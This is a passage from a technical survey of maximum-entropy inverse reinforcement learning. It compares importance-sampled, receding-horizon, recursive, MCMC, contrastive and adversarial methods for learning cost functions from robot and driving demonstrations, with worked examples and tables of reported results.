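As printed, this formula penalises only cost increases of more than 1 per step. A formula that required the cost to fall at every step would have +1 in place of −1.

In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the smoothness penalty improved results in all four settings tested, and the robot failed to insert the peg without it. The second penalty helped in three settings. Both penalties build in assumptions about the task, and the second suits tasks that progress towards a goal. Gleave and Toyer make the same point about the penalties and the form of the cost network. Good results on such tasks therefore don't show that the likelihood alone would have found a useful cost.

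### What the experiments found

Finn and colleagues compared true and estimated demonstration densities using 40 simulated demonstrations from four known Gaussian trajectory distributions, in which a point mass travels to the origin from different starting positions. Even with the true density, the divergence was 231, or about 2.3 per time step, whereas a perfect match would give zero.

Removing parts of the method had clearer effects. Without importance weights, the learned trajectories had roughly the right mean but far too much variance. Without the entropy term, the mean was again similar but the variance was zero. Comparing only the average paths would have missed both failures.

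The main tests used a PR2, a two-armed robot, controlled through the torques on the seven joints of one arm. People demonstrated each task by moving the arm by hand. In the dish task, the robot had to place a plate in a particular slot of a rack without breaking the plate. The 20 demonstrations covered nine positions along a 43 cm rack, and the cost learning used a tenth position between them. The researchers also wrote a cost by hand, but it made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

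In the pouring task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into a target cup, which it could locate only through features learned from camera images. The target cup's position varied within a 28 × 13 cm rectangle across the 30 demonstrations. The score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup, averaged over two cup positions.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy learning | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
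|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

An affine cost, which is quadratic in the robot's raw state but has no learned features, was too simple for pouring. With a neural network cost, adapting the proposal made a large difference on both the pouring and dish tasks. The adaptive method used no more samples for cost learning than relative entropy learning did. On the dish task, it used 90 samples and relative entropy learning used 100.

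The last column is more relevant to inverse reinforcement learning because it tests the cost without the policy that was trained alongside it. On the pouring task, the score fell from 84.7% to 34% when a new policy used a finished cost at a new cup position. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from two positions and one robot, but the gap is large.

Finn and colleagues attribute the gap to the learned cost being local, because the samples cover only the region the policy explored and the demonstrations cover only a small part of the task's possible variation. They suggest that training on a new cup position gives the cost more information about what separates success from failure there. For the hardest tasks, they recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost.

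Alternating between cost and policy updates can hide errors in the cost. If the policy enters a region where the cost is wrongly low, the next round adds trajectories from that region to the pool, and the cost there rises. These corrections stop once the cost is finished, so a new policy trained on it may start far from the old samples and exploit a remaining error.

### Planning over a short horizon

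Long trajectories make importance weights uneven, as the ten-choice driver showed. Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022), in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the problem by comparing short segments. Their method plans K steps ahead from the current state, carries out the first action and plans again. At every step it does the following:

1. Sample M sequences of K actions from a Gaussian centred on the current plan.
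2. Run each sequence in a simulator and add up the learned cost S of the states it visits.
3. Give each sequence a weight that falls exponentially with S, with a correction for where the Gaussian is centred, and scale the weights to add up to one.
4. Update the cost with the gradient for demonstration segments minus the weighted gradient for the samples.
5. Replace the plan with the weighted average of the sampled sequences, carry out its first action and move on one step.

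The cost update and the policy improvement use the same weights. The normaliser now covers K actions instead of the whole task. For the driver with independent choices, the uniform proposal needs about 1,150 samples for each effective sample over ten choices, but only about 8 over three.

The method needs a simulator that can restart from any intermediate state, which rules out most physical robots. It also assumes that the cost separates into a learned state cost and a fixed quadratic penalty on actions, but it can learn from recorded states without the demonstrator's actions.

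Matching short segments could let errors build up over a long task. Xu and colleagues prove that if the divergence at every step is below ε, the total variation distance between the demonstrator's and the learned policy's state distributions is below T√(ε/2), where T is the number of steps in the task. This bound grows linearly with T, whereas the standard bound for directly copying actions grows quadratically. But total variation distance can't exceed 1, so for a task of 1,000 steps the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002.

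The experiments covered six simulated control tasks, each repeated ten times, but didn't include guided cost learning. The strongest baseline was f-IRL, which learns a reward by matching the distribution of visited states. Without noise, the receding-horizon method and f-IRL performed about equally on four tasks. The receding-horizon method did better on the other two, reaching 105% of the demonstrator's return against 76% on a lunar lander, and 40% against 9% on car racing from images.

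Xu and colleagues also used costs learned without noise to train new policies in environments with strong noise added to the controls. The table gives returns as a share of the demonstrator's return without noise. The first column shows how far the demonstrator's own return fell under the same noise.

| Task | Demonstrator under noise | Receding-horizon cost | f-IRL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
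| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Car racing | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

On the ant, the demonstrator did worse under the same noise, so the fall to 0.15 is not necessarily a failure of the cost. On the walker, the new policy almost matched the demonstrator. The hopper and car racing results are more consistent with errors in the cost.

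The choice of K affects both the final score and the amount of simulation needed. On the hopper, where a task lasts 1,000 steps, K = 5 led to a final score of about 1,100. K = 20 reached 3,072, close to the demonstrator's 3,222, and passed 3,000 within a million simulated steps. K = 100 reached 3,083 but took over ten million steps to stabilise above 3,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a short horizon can also tie the learned cost to the planner used in training, and they left tests with other planners for later work.

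### Updating the cost one observation at a time

Some applications leave no time to collect a pool of trajectories. For instance, a target may need to infer a radar's objective while the radar is chasing it. The logarithm in log Ẑ makes this difficult because it applies to an average over all samples and doesn't split into a separate term for each sample.

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sampled loss with an upper bound that does split. If every weight lies between a and b, then

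log(average of w) ≤ average of log w + log[(a + b)²/(4ab)]

The last term doesn't depend on θ as long as a and b are fixed limits. Since log w = −c − log q, and q stays fixed during the cost update, minimising the bound means minimising

(mean cost of demonstrations) − (mean cost of samples)

The new loss replaces log Z with the average of log w, so its gradient has no importance weights. In expectation, log Z exceeds that average by KL(q‖p), so the replacement is accurate only when the policy's distribution q is close to the model distribution p. In the four-trajectory example with ten demonstrations, the exact gradient for A's cost is +0.038. The new loss gives the same gradient if the samples come from the model, but +0.45 if they come from the uniform proposal.

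The bound can be very loose. For the uniform proposal, it allows a gap of 3.6 when the real gap is about 1.0. If log w can range over 100 units, as it easily may for a long trajectory, the bound allows a gap of almost 99. Ghanem and colleagues don't measure how tight the bound is and rely on their experimental results instead.

For each new observation from the demonstrator, the method draws one sample from its policy and updates the parameters:

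θ ← θ − P[∇c(demonstration) − ∇c(sample)]

The matrix P acts as a learning rate and accumulates information about the curvature of the loss, much as a Kalman filter does. The policy then adapts to the new cost before the next observation.

Ghanem and colleagues compared the method with guided cost learning and several others, using 12 random seeds per task. They gave all methods the sampling-based planner from the receding-horizon work, so the version of guided cost learning they tested differs from the one Finn and colleagues designed. Scores are returns relative to the demonstrator's, averaged over all training episodes.

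| Task | Recursive method | Guided cost learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole balancing | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Mountain car | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.50 | −0.23 |
| Hopper | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The scores are averaged over training, so they reflect how fast a method learns as well as how good its final cost is. The half-cheetah scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.59 for the recursive method and 1.27 for guided cost learning. When guided cost learning also had to update after every observation, its score rose to 0.10 on the half-cheetah but fell to 0.84 on cart-pole.

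In the radar task, the score was the amount of information the radar gathered about the target's position when acting on the learned reward. Over five seeds, the recursive method averaged 925 and guided cost learning averaged 423. But the recursive method's scores come from trajectories recorded while its cost was still changing, so they measure learning speed more directly than the quality of the final cost.

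The method also stores a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The radar network has 641 parameters, which gives about 411,000 entries. Finn and colleagues' largest simulated cost network had about 16,000 parameters and would need about 256 million entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest approximating the matrix for larger networks but haven't tested this.

### Missed modes

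Adapting the policy doesn't guarantee that it covers every low-cost region. Suppose the model has two equally likely modes (groups of trajectories) and the policy matches one of them perfectly. F is then only log 2 ≈ 0.69 above its minimum. A simple policy that spreads across both modes may have a higher F, because it also produces high-cost trajectories between them. Finn, Christiano and colleagues call this behaviour mode-seeking.

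The missing half of Z can't be detected from the samples, because they all have weight Z/2. The effective sample size is therefore at its maximum, and the estimate of Z has zero sample variance. Receding-horizon sampling has the same weakness, since all its samples lie around one plan.

Adding the demonstrations to the samples helps only if the missed mode contains demonstrations. Suppose the four-trajectory example has a fifth trajectory, E, which nobody demonstrated and to which the cost network gives a cost of −3. The true Z is now about 21.6, and the model gives E 93% of the probability. If the policy never produces E, the estimate of Z stays at 1.51, and the gradient contains no term that would raise E's cost. Finn, Christiano and colleagues note that energy-based models in general have this problem, since training can leave wrongly low energy on modes that the sampler fails to find.

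The error may appear only when someone trains a new policy with a better search. That policy finds E and chooses it over everything in the demonstrations.

Training several policies from different starting points gives a partial check for missed regions. Each policy's score, −F(q), is a lower bound on log Z. If one policy's bound is clearly higher than another policy's estimate of log Z, the second has missed something. Agreement between the policies is only weak evidence that they have covered everything, since they may all have missed the same region.

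### Sampling from the model with Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from the current model without training a policy. They start from some trajectory and change it repeatedly at random, in such a way that its distribution approaches p. Langevin dynamics is a common version for continuous actions. With u for the sequence of actions and δ for the step size, each step is

u ← u − (δ²/2)∇c(u) + δ × (standard Gaussian noise)

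The gradient moves the sequence towards lower cost, and the noise keeps it from settling at a minimum. The step uses only the gradient of the cost, so it doesn't require Z. Once the chain has run long enough, averaging ∇c over its samples, without importance weights, estimates the second half of the loss gradient.

*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* runs Langevin dynamics over whole action sequences in the inner loop of cost learning. Each Langevin step needs the gradient of the total cost with respect to every action, including that action's effect on later states. This requires a differentiable model of the system's dynamics, whereas guided cost learning can learn from trajectories collected on a physical robot.

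Langevin chains also have trouble with separate modes. To move from one mode to another, a chain must cross the cost barrier between them, and the typical wait grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height. A barrier of 10 units multiplies the wait by about 22,000. Finn, Christiano and colleagues warn that such chains can take arbitrarily long to produce a diverse set of samples.

*Towards Improving Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via MCMC Methods* (2024) samples single actions for a given observation and tries to improve mixing by starting chains from random noise and keeping a buffer of past samples from which later chains can continue. Chains with different starting points can reach different valleys, but the share of chains in each valley depends on where they started. If one of two valleys holds 90% of the probability and half the chains start in each, short runs will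 still give roughly equal shares. The samples are guaranteed to match the model only as the number of steps goes to infinity. A finite chain doesn't provide a density for its samples, so importance weights can't correct the shares.

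## Contrastive losses that pick the demonstration out of a set

A contrastive loss trains the cost through a guessing task that does not require Z. Each set contains one demonstration and K negative samples drawn from the proposal distribution q, in shuffled order. The model assigns each of the K + 1 trajectories a probability of being the demonstration, and training raises the probability assigned to the actual demonstration. This version of the task is called ranking noise-contrastive estimation.

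### Why Z cancels

Suppose demonstrations follow the maximum-entropy model p. If trajectory i is the demonstration, then p produced τᵢ and q produced all the others. Every position in the shuffled set is equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

P(i) = p(τᵢ) ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ q(τⱼ) / Σₖ p(τₖ) ∏ⱼ≠ₖ q(τⱼ)

Dividing top and bottom by the product of all K + 1 values of q leaves

P(i) = [p(τᵢ)/q(τᵢ)] / Σₖ [p(τₖ)/q(τₖ)]

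Now substitute p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z. Every term contains the same factor 1/Z, which cancels:

P(i) = exp(−c(τᵢ) − log q(τᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(−c(τₖ) − log q(τₖ))

This is a softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and scales the results to sum to one. The exponential of each score is the importance weight w(τ), so a candidate's probability is its share of the total weight. The loss is −log P for the true demonstration, averaged over demonstrations and draws of negatives.

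The log q term has the same purpose as in importance sampling. In the four-trajectory example, suppose the candidates are A and D, and the negative came from the skewed proposal, which produces A 10% of the time and D 70%. The costs alone favour A as the demonstration by e⁵ ≈ 148 to 1. D is also seven times as likely as A to be drawn as a negative, which raises the odds to 1,039 to 1.

Ma and Collins (2018) proved in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* that minimising the expected loss gives the correct distribution for any K, even K = 1. The proof assumes that some parameter setting gives the true distribution and that q can produce every trajectory. For any candidate set, the expected loss is the cross-entropy between the true posterior and the model's, which is smallest when the two agree. If they agree on every set, the model gives the right relative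 values of p/q for every pair of trajectories, and therefore the right p. As with the exact loss, the costs are determined only up to a constant.

Ma and Collins point out that importance sampling gives a biased gradient for any finite number of samples, whereas the optimum of the ranking loss doesn't depend on the number of negatives, K. Their result assumes unlimited demonstrations, though, and K still affects the error when demonstrations are limited.

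Z also cancels when it differs between prompts or starting states, as long as all the candidates in a set share the same Z. Binary noise-contrastive estimation, which classifies trajectories one at a time, instead fits Z as an extra parameter, as Martino (2026) explains in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*.

### Easy and hard negatives

Write τ₀ for the demonstration. The gradient of the loss for one candidate set is

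∇L = (1 − P(0)) ∇c(τ₀) − Σ P(k) ∇c(τₖ), summed over the negatives

A step against this gradient lowers the demonstration's cost and raises each negative's cost in proportion to the probability the model assigns it. If the model is almost certain which trajectory is the demonstration, the coefficients in the gradient are all close to zero. With A as the demonstration and D as the only negative, they are about 0.001 under the skewed proposal. With B as the negative, they are 0.27, about 280 times as large.

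A tiny gradient doesn't mean the costs are right. If the model gave D a cost of 10 instead of 5, it would pick out A about as well, and the loss on that pair would fall by less than 0.001. Singh, Tu and Sindhwani (2023), in *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies*, call it posterior collapse when the negatives are so easy that training stalls before the model is correct.

A low contrastive loss can therefore be a bad sign, because a loss near zero shows only that the negatives were easy to rule out. If the proposal matches the demonstrator exactly, even a perfect model can do no better than chance, and its loss with K negatives is log(K + 1), or about 2.4 when K = 10.

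More negatives raise the chance of including a hard one. A single negative from the skewed proposal is D 70% of the time, but ten negatives include at least one A, B or C 97% of the time. Long trajectories make hard negatives much rarer. For the driver with ten choices, a demonstration is typically about 200 times as likely under the model as under the uniform proposal, while the same ratio averages 1 for negatives. With ten negatives, the correct model therefore gives the demonstration a probability of about 200/210, or 95%. Under the skewed proposal, the demonstration's ratio is about 1.7 million, and the gradient coefficients shrink to around 0.000006.

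Improving the proposal usually helps more than increasing K. Singh and colleagues show that if q equals the demonstrator's distribution and there are many demonstrations, the variance of the fitted parameters is 1 + 1/K times that of exact maximum likelihood, so one negative doubles the variance and ten increase it by 10%. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the proposal to the demonstrations and training the cost with the ranking loss. The proposal is a normalising flow, a neural network that can generate samples and compute their density. They report that the resulting robot policies were competitive with diffusion models at planning paths around obstacles and pushing blocks.

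### Leaving out the proposal

Some methods take the softmax over −c(τ) alone. This is harmless if q is uniform, because log q is then the same for every candidate and cancels. Otherwise the learned cost absorbs the missing term. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the scores still have to equal log p − log q up to a constant, so the learned cost is

ĉ(τ) = c(τ) + log q(τ) + constant

The table shows this cost for four proposals, shifted so that A has cost 0. The adapted policy from the previous section gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

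| Trajectory | True cost | Uniform proposal | Skewed proposal | Adapted policy | Proposal equal to demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6.95 | 2.70 | 0 |

When log q is missing from the loss, the skewed proposal exaggerates the gap between A and D by log 7 ≈ 1.95, because it produces D seven times as often as A. The adapted policy shrinks all the gaps. A proposal that matches the demonstrator makes the learned cost completely flat, even though it gives nearly the best precision with the correct loss. The uncorrected loss can also reverse the order. If a proposal produces A 80% of the time and B 10%, B gets a learned cost 1.08 lower than A's.

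Singh and colleagues derived this error for implicit behaviour cloning, which trains a robot policy by scoring possible actions and omits the log q term from its loss. In their example, demonstrated actions follow a normal distribution with mean 1, negatives follow one with mean 0, and both have variance 1. The model is also normal with variance 1, and only its mean is unknown. The corrected loss has its optimum at a mean of 1, but with very many negatives the uncorrected optimum moves to 2, because the product of the fitted density and the proposal density, once normalised, must have mean 1. Uniform negatives would remove the bias, but in high dimensions most of them are too easy to tell from demonstrations for the model to learn much.

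Leaving out log q is correct when the model itself is defined relative to the proposal:

p(τ) = q(τ) exp(−c(τ)) / Z

Here q cancels from the posterior along with Z. Relative entropy learning has a target of this form, with the baseline policy's distribution as q, and *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form to recover rewards from language models. The cost then describes how the demonstrator departs from the baseline. A planner needs both the cost and the baseline to reproduce the behaviour, so optimising the cost alone solves a different problem.

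The flattening can be useful. Lee, Suh and Lee (2026), in *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions*, train a model of an environment by having it identify which action led to the next observation. They draw the alternative actions from a distribution fitted to past behaviour in the same situation. If the fit is exact, a score that ignores the next observation can't beat chance, so the network has to represent what the actions did.

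### Path-integral methods

The missing term matters for an influential family of robotics methods. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals* (Aghasadeghi and Bretl, 2011) and *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) both sample trajectories near a demonstration. They then choose the cost that maximises the demonstration's probability in a softmax over the set, without importance weights.

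The defence comes from path-integral control, a theory of systems in which random noise acts through the same channels as the controls. If the penalty on control effort has the right relation to the size of the noise, the optimal trajectory distribution is q₀(τ)exp(−s(τ))/Z, where q₀ is the uncontrolled system's trajectory distribution and s is the cost of the states visited. This is the relative form again, so samples from the uncontrolled system need no weights.

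Samples near a demonstration don't come from the uncontrolled system, so the uncorrected loss can learn the wrong cost. Suppose demonstrators choose a single control value u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the true cost is u²/2. If the negatives have a standard deviation of 2, the uncorrected loss learns 0.375u², which has three quarters of the true curvature. At a standard deviation of 1, the learned cost is flat. At 0.5, it is −1.5u², which assigns the highest cost to u = 0, the demonstrators' most likely choice.

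Centring the samples on each demonstration causes a further problem, because the negatives then depend on the trajectory that the model is meant to find. Adding noise to a smooth movement makes it rougher and, on average, increases any sum of squares, such as control effort. The loss can therefore give smoothness a large weight even if the demonstrator didn't care about it. This may be harmless when the goal is for a robot to repeat a smooth movement, but it makes the weights poor evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

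### MO-IRL

Noisy copies of a demonstration also tend to miss the mistakes that a planner would make. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, keep the unweighted softmax but get the comparison trajectories from an optimal-control solver. Their method, MO-IRL, uses a cost w·Φ(τ), where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory and the weights w can't be negative. With Φ* for the demonstration's features and Φᵢ for those of comparison trajectory i, the loss is

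log(1 + Σ exp(−w·(Φᵢ − Φ*)))

The method works as follows:

1. Set every weight to 0.01 and have the solver find the best trajectory for those weights. This is the first comparison trajectory.
2. Find a change Δw that reduces the loss, with penalties that keep the change small and favour changing few weights.
3. Solve the control problem again with the new weights. Accept the change if the new trajectory is closer to the demonstration, either in its features or in its cost under the new weights.
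4. If neither has improved enough, divide the step by four and try again. Stop the algorithm after ten failed attempts.
5. Otherwise, add the new trajectory to the comparison set, discard the oldest ones and return to step 2.

The method can also compare the later parts of trajectories separately, which gives the loss more terms to learn from.

Mehrdad and colleagues describe the loss in step 2 as giving each comparison trajectory its own weight, γᵢ = exp(−w·(Φᵢ − Φ*)), computed from the current w. These are not importance weights, since they don't contain q. Multiplying γᵢ by exp(−Δw·(Φᵢ − Φ*)) gives the original softmax term at the new weights w + Δw. The solver returns a single trajectory, not a random sample, so there is no useful density to correct for. In practice, MO-IRL is closer to a search for a w under which the demonstration scores better than the planner's own solutions than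 to an estimate of the maximum-entropy model.

In all the tests, the comparison set contained only the latest solver trajectory. With one such trajectory, the loss has no minimum if some allowed weights give the demonstration a lower cost than the comparison, because scaling up those weights keeps reducing the loss. The method therefore depends heavily on the penalties and the acceptance test. In a point-mass task with four obstacles, it failed completely when the penalties, the acceptance test and the partial trajectories were all removed. With only the partial trajectories restored, some paths reached the target. With the acceptance test restored as well, every path reached the target, but several hit obstacles. The full method gave the best results.

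The same kind of solver generated the demonstrations using known weights, so the demonstrator was close to optimal and the features were correct. The tasks were to move a point mass to a target past one, four or five obstacles and to move a simulated seven-joint Kuka arm around four boxes. One baseline was a path-integral method by Kalakrishnan, Theodorou and Schaal (2010) that used only 20 noisy copies of the demonstration. The other was Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method, which started from 20 noisy copies and added solver trajectories. The table gives the true cost of each method's trajectory divided by that of the trajectory planned with the true weights. An asterisk marks runs that never reached the target.

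| Task | MO-IRL | Aghasadeghi and Bretl | Kalakrishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, one obstacle | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| Point mass, four obstacles | 1.19 | 11.8* | 12.5* |
| Point mass, five obstacles | 1.13 | 1.16 | 12.3* |
| Arm, original task | 1.14 | 1.18 | 42* |
| Arm, obstacles and target moved | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.08* |

On the arm, MO-IRL needed 14 trajectories, compared with 55 for Aghasadeghi and Bretl's method. MO-IRL's early solutions went through the boxes, which was direct evidence that the cost had to penalise collisions. The results suggest that the planner's own mistakes make better negatives than noisy copies, but the methods also differ in how they update the weights. None of the three methods corrects for the proposal, so the comparison doesn't show how much a correction would help.

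In the last row, where the obstacles were moved, the true weights produced a trajectory that hit them, while MO-IRL's trajectory avoided them at twice the true cost. Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that small, balanced weights may explain this but leave the question open.

They also warn that trajectories outside the comparison set, like trajectory E in the previous section, may be more probable than the demonstration. Running the solver after every update helps find such trajectories but can still miss some.

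### Planners that choose from a list

A planner that chooses only from a fixed list of candidates avoids this problem, because the normaliser is then a sum over the list and can be computed exactly.

Research on driving had already been moving in this direction. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) built a sampler for continuous driving trajectories. *Planning on the fast lane* (2020) applied path-integral learning to a driving planner, with a network that predicts the reward weights for the next planning cycle. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) generated one set of trajectories for each recorded scene and stored their features for reuse at every training step.

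*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington et al., 2022) describes such a planner, DriveIRL, which drove a car on public roads. It generates 50 to 150 paths along the route, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A safety filter removes any path on which the car couldn't follow the plan for one second and then brake safely. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters scores the rest, and the car follows the best one.

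The human driver's exact path is almost never on the list, so training uses the nearest candidate as the demonstration. Using the human path itself raised the collision rate in simulation from 0.1% to 1.2% and lowered the comfort score from 0.84 to 0.55, probably because a network can tell a human path from a generated one by details that don't matter for driving. The score would then reflect how the generator differs from people, which resembles the error from a missing log q. Choosing the nearest candidate before removing unsafe paths led to an even higher collision rate of 3.6%.

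DriveIRL also multiplies each scene's loss by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated candidate. This gives little weight to scenes the model already gets right. Without this factor, the collision rate was 0.4%.

Even when the normaliser is exact, the learned cost depends on which paths the generator lists, not only on the demonstrations. Suppose drivers in a given situation brake half the time and accelerate half the time, but the generator lists 40 braking paths and 10 accelerating ones. If all the paths within each group have the same cost, the model can match the drivers only by giving each braking path a cost log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than each accelerating path. A planner that takes the lowest-cost path would then always accelerate.

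DriveIRL was trained and tested on data from about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas. Lane changes were removed because the aim was mainly to learn how to follow traffic. On 3,000 test scenes, its collision rate was 0.1% with the safety filter and 0.3% without it, compared with 0.5% for a standard hand-designed model of car following. DriveIRL also stayed about twice as close to the human path as that model, but its comfort score was lower. In a separate test of six-second plans, the candidate nearest the human path was on average four times as close to it as the candidate the network chose using its learned score, so the list usually contained a better match than the one chosen.

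Without the safety filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in areas where the test rules required it. These short drives show that the system can work in dense traffic, but not how much of its safety comes from the learned cost.

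*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) also uses a softmax over candidate trajectories, with a linear cost that is easier to interpret than DriveIRL's network. The method predicts how other road users would react to each candidate before scoring it. It can therefore assign a higher cost to a candidate that forces another driver to brake, but errors in the predicted reactions can also affect the learned weights.

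## Binary classification, adversarial training and their equivalence to importance sampling

Binary noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, trains a classifier to predict whether a single trajectory is a demonstration or a sample from the proposal q. Z does not cancel because there is no set of candidates to normalise over, so the method fits Z as an additional parameter.

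### Z as a parameter of a classifier

Pool N demonstrations with M samples from q. If the demonstrations follow the maximum-entropy model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a trajectory from the pool is a demonstration:

η(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + (M/N) q(τ)]

The log odds that τ is a demonstration are −c(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z − log(M/N), so the classifier is a logistic regression with log Z in its intercept. The loss sums −log η(τ) over the demonstrations and −log(1 − η(τ)) over the samples from q. Training minimises this loss jointly over the cost parameters and Z.

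Maximum likelihood can't fit Z as a free parameter because its loss, the mean demonstration cost plus log Z, falls without limit as Z approaches zero, as Martino points out. In the classifier, a Z that is too small makes proposal samples look like demonstrations, which the second half of the loss penalises. In the four-trajectory example with its true costs, a uniform proposal and equal numbers of demonstrations and samples, setting Z to 0.5 instead of 1.510 gives an average predicted probability of 68% that a trajectory is a demonstration, although only half of the pool are demonstrations. At the best Z, the predicted number of demonstrations equals the actual number.

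Z can be a single free parameter, even though the true normaliser changes with the cost parameters, because it has to be right only at the final cost. With unlimited data, the best classifier has odds proportional to p/q. If the model can represent the demonstrator's distribution p, then exp(−c)/Z must equal p. Since p sums to one, Z must be the normaliser of the learned cost. A flexible network doesn't need the extra parameter, because adding a constant to every cost has the same effect as rescaling Z.

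A single estimate of Z is not enough when each prompt or destination has its own Z. Suppose a taxi firm records two trips equally often, one with routes of 2 and 3 miles and the other with routes of 20 and 21 miles. The drivers' true cost is 1 per mile, so on both trips they take the shorter route 73% of the time. The two normalisers differ by a factor of e¹⁸, or about 66 million. With a uniform proposal, unlimited data and a single Z, the binary loss learns a cost of only about 0.003 per mile, because a higher cost would make the classifier classify nearly all the long routes as proposal samples. The ranking loss compares routes within a trip and learns the correct cost of 1.

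Ma and Collins proved more generally that the ranking loss gives consistent estimates for such conditional models under weaker assumptions than the binary loss. Fitting a separate Z for every context would fix the taxi example, but a prompt that occurs once provides only one demonstration for estimating its Z, and a new prompt provides none. A network can predict log Z from the prompt, but its errors then affect the cost.

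### Adversarial training with a known density

Noise-contrastive estimation keeps q fixed, whereas generative adversarial networks train it too. A discriminator learns to tell the generator's samples from real data, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. The discriminator is usually an unrestricted network, because most generators can't compute the density of their own samples.

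A policy can compute the probabilities of its own actions. Finn, Christiano and colleagues therefore put the policy's density q and the maximum-entropy model inside the discriminator:

D(τ) = [exp(−c(τ))/Z] / [exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)]

This is the classifier above with M = N. It depends only on the ratio of the model to q, so unknown transition probabilities cancel, as they do in importance weights.

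To find the best Z, write μ̃(τ) = ½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ). This is an estimate of the density of the pool, which is half demonstrations and half policy samples. Setting the derivative of the discriminator's loss with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = average over the pool of exp(−c(τ))/μ̃(τ)

The right-hand side is an importance-sampling estimate with the pool as its proposal. The true density of the demonstrations is unknown, so μ̃ uses the current model instead. Since μ̃ also contains Z, solving the equation takes several iterations.

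With that Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss is

(mean of ∇c over the demonstrations) − (average over the pool of [exp(−c(τ))/(Z μ̃(τ))] ∇c(τ))

Guided cost learning has the same gradient if its importance weights use μ̃ and the differentiation treats μ̃ as a constant.

The generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) − log D over its own trajectories, which is the sum of two common generator losses. Substituting D turns this into

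E_q[c(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z

Z is a parameter of the discriminator, so it stays fixed while the generator trains. The rest of the generator's loss is the expected cost minus the entropy, which is the objective F(q) of the policy search in guided cost learning.

Including q also makes the best cost independent of the policy. The discriminator is optimal whenever exp(−c)/Z equals the demonstrators' distribution, whichever policy produced the other half of the pool. An ordinary discriminator has to learn a new function each time the policy changes. Finn, Christiano and colleagues expected this independence to make training more stable but didn't test it.

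### Where the equivalence stops

Finn, Christiano and colleagues describe the estimate of Z as unbiased without any assumptions about the generator. That is true if μ̃ is the real density of the pool, but during training the current cost is wrong, so μ̃ is wrong too.

Suppose that a new network gives A, B, C and D a cost of 0 each, so the true normaliser is 4. The demonstrators follow the original model with costs 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the policy is the skewed proposal. Even with unlimited demonstrations and samples, the best Z for the discriminator is about 5.25. If the weights used the true density of the demonstrations, the estimate would be exactly 4. The gradients differ as well:

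| Trajectory | Gradient of the exact likelihood loss | Gradient of the discriminator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.412 | +0.163 |
| B | −0.006 | +0.018 |
| C | −0.160 | −0.035 |
| D | −0.246 | −0.146 |

The discriminator's gradient is smaller for A, C and D, and for B it has the opposite sign. So adversarial training matches the importance-sampling estimator that uses the model as a stand-in, but it doesn't follow the gradient of the exact likelihood until the stand-in is accurate.

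The match also requires treating μ̃ as a constant. Finn, Christiano and colleagues justify this on the grounds that μ̃ only supplies weights for estimating Z. But this μ̃ contains the cost, so holding it constant leaves out part of the derivative. If we differentiate μ̃ as well and hold only its Z fixed, the gradient at the true cost is p(τ)D(τ) with respect to each trajectory's cost. This is positive everywhere, so training would keep lowering every cost even though the model was already correct.

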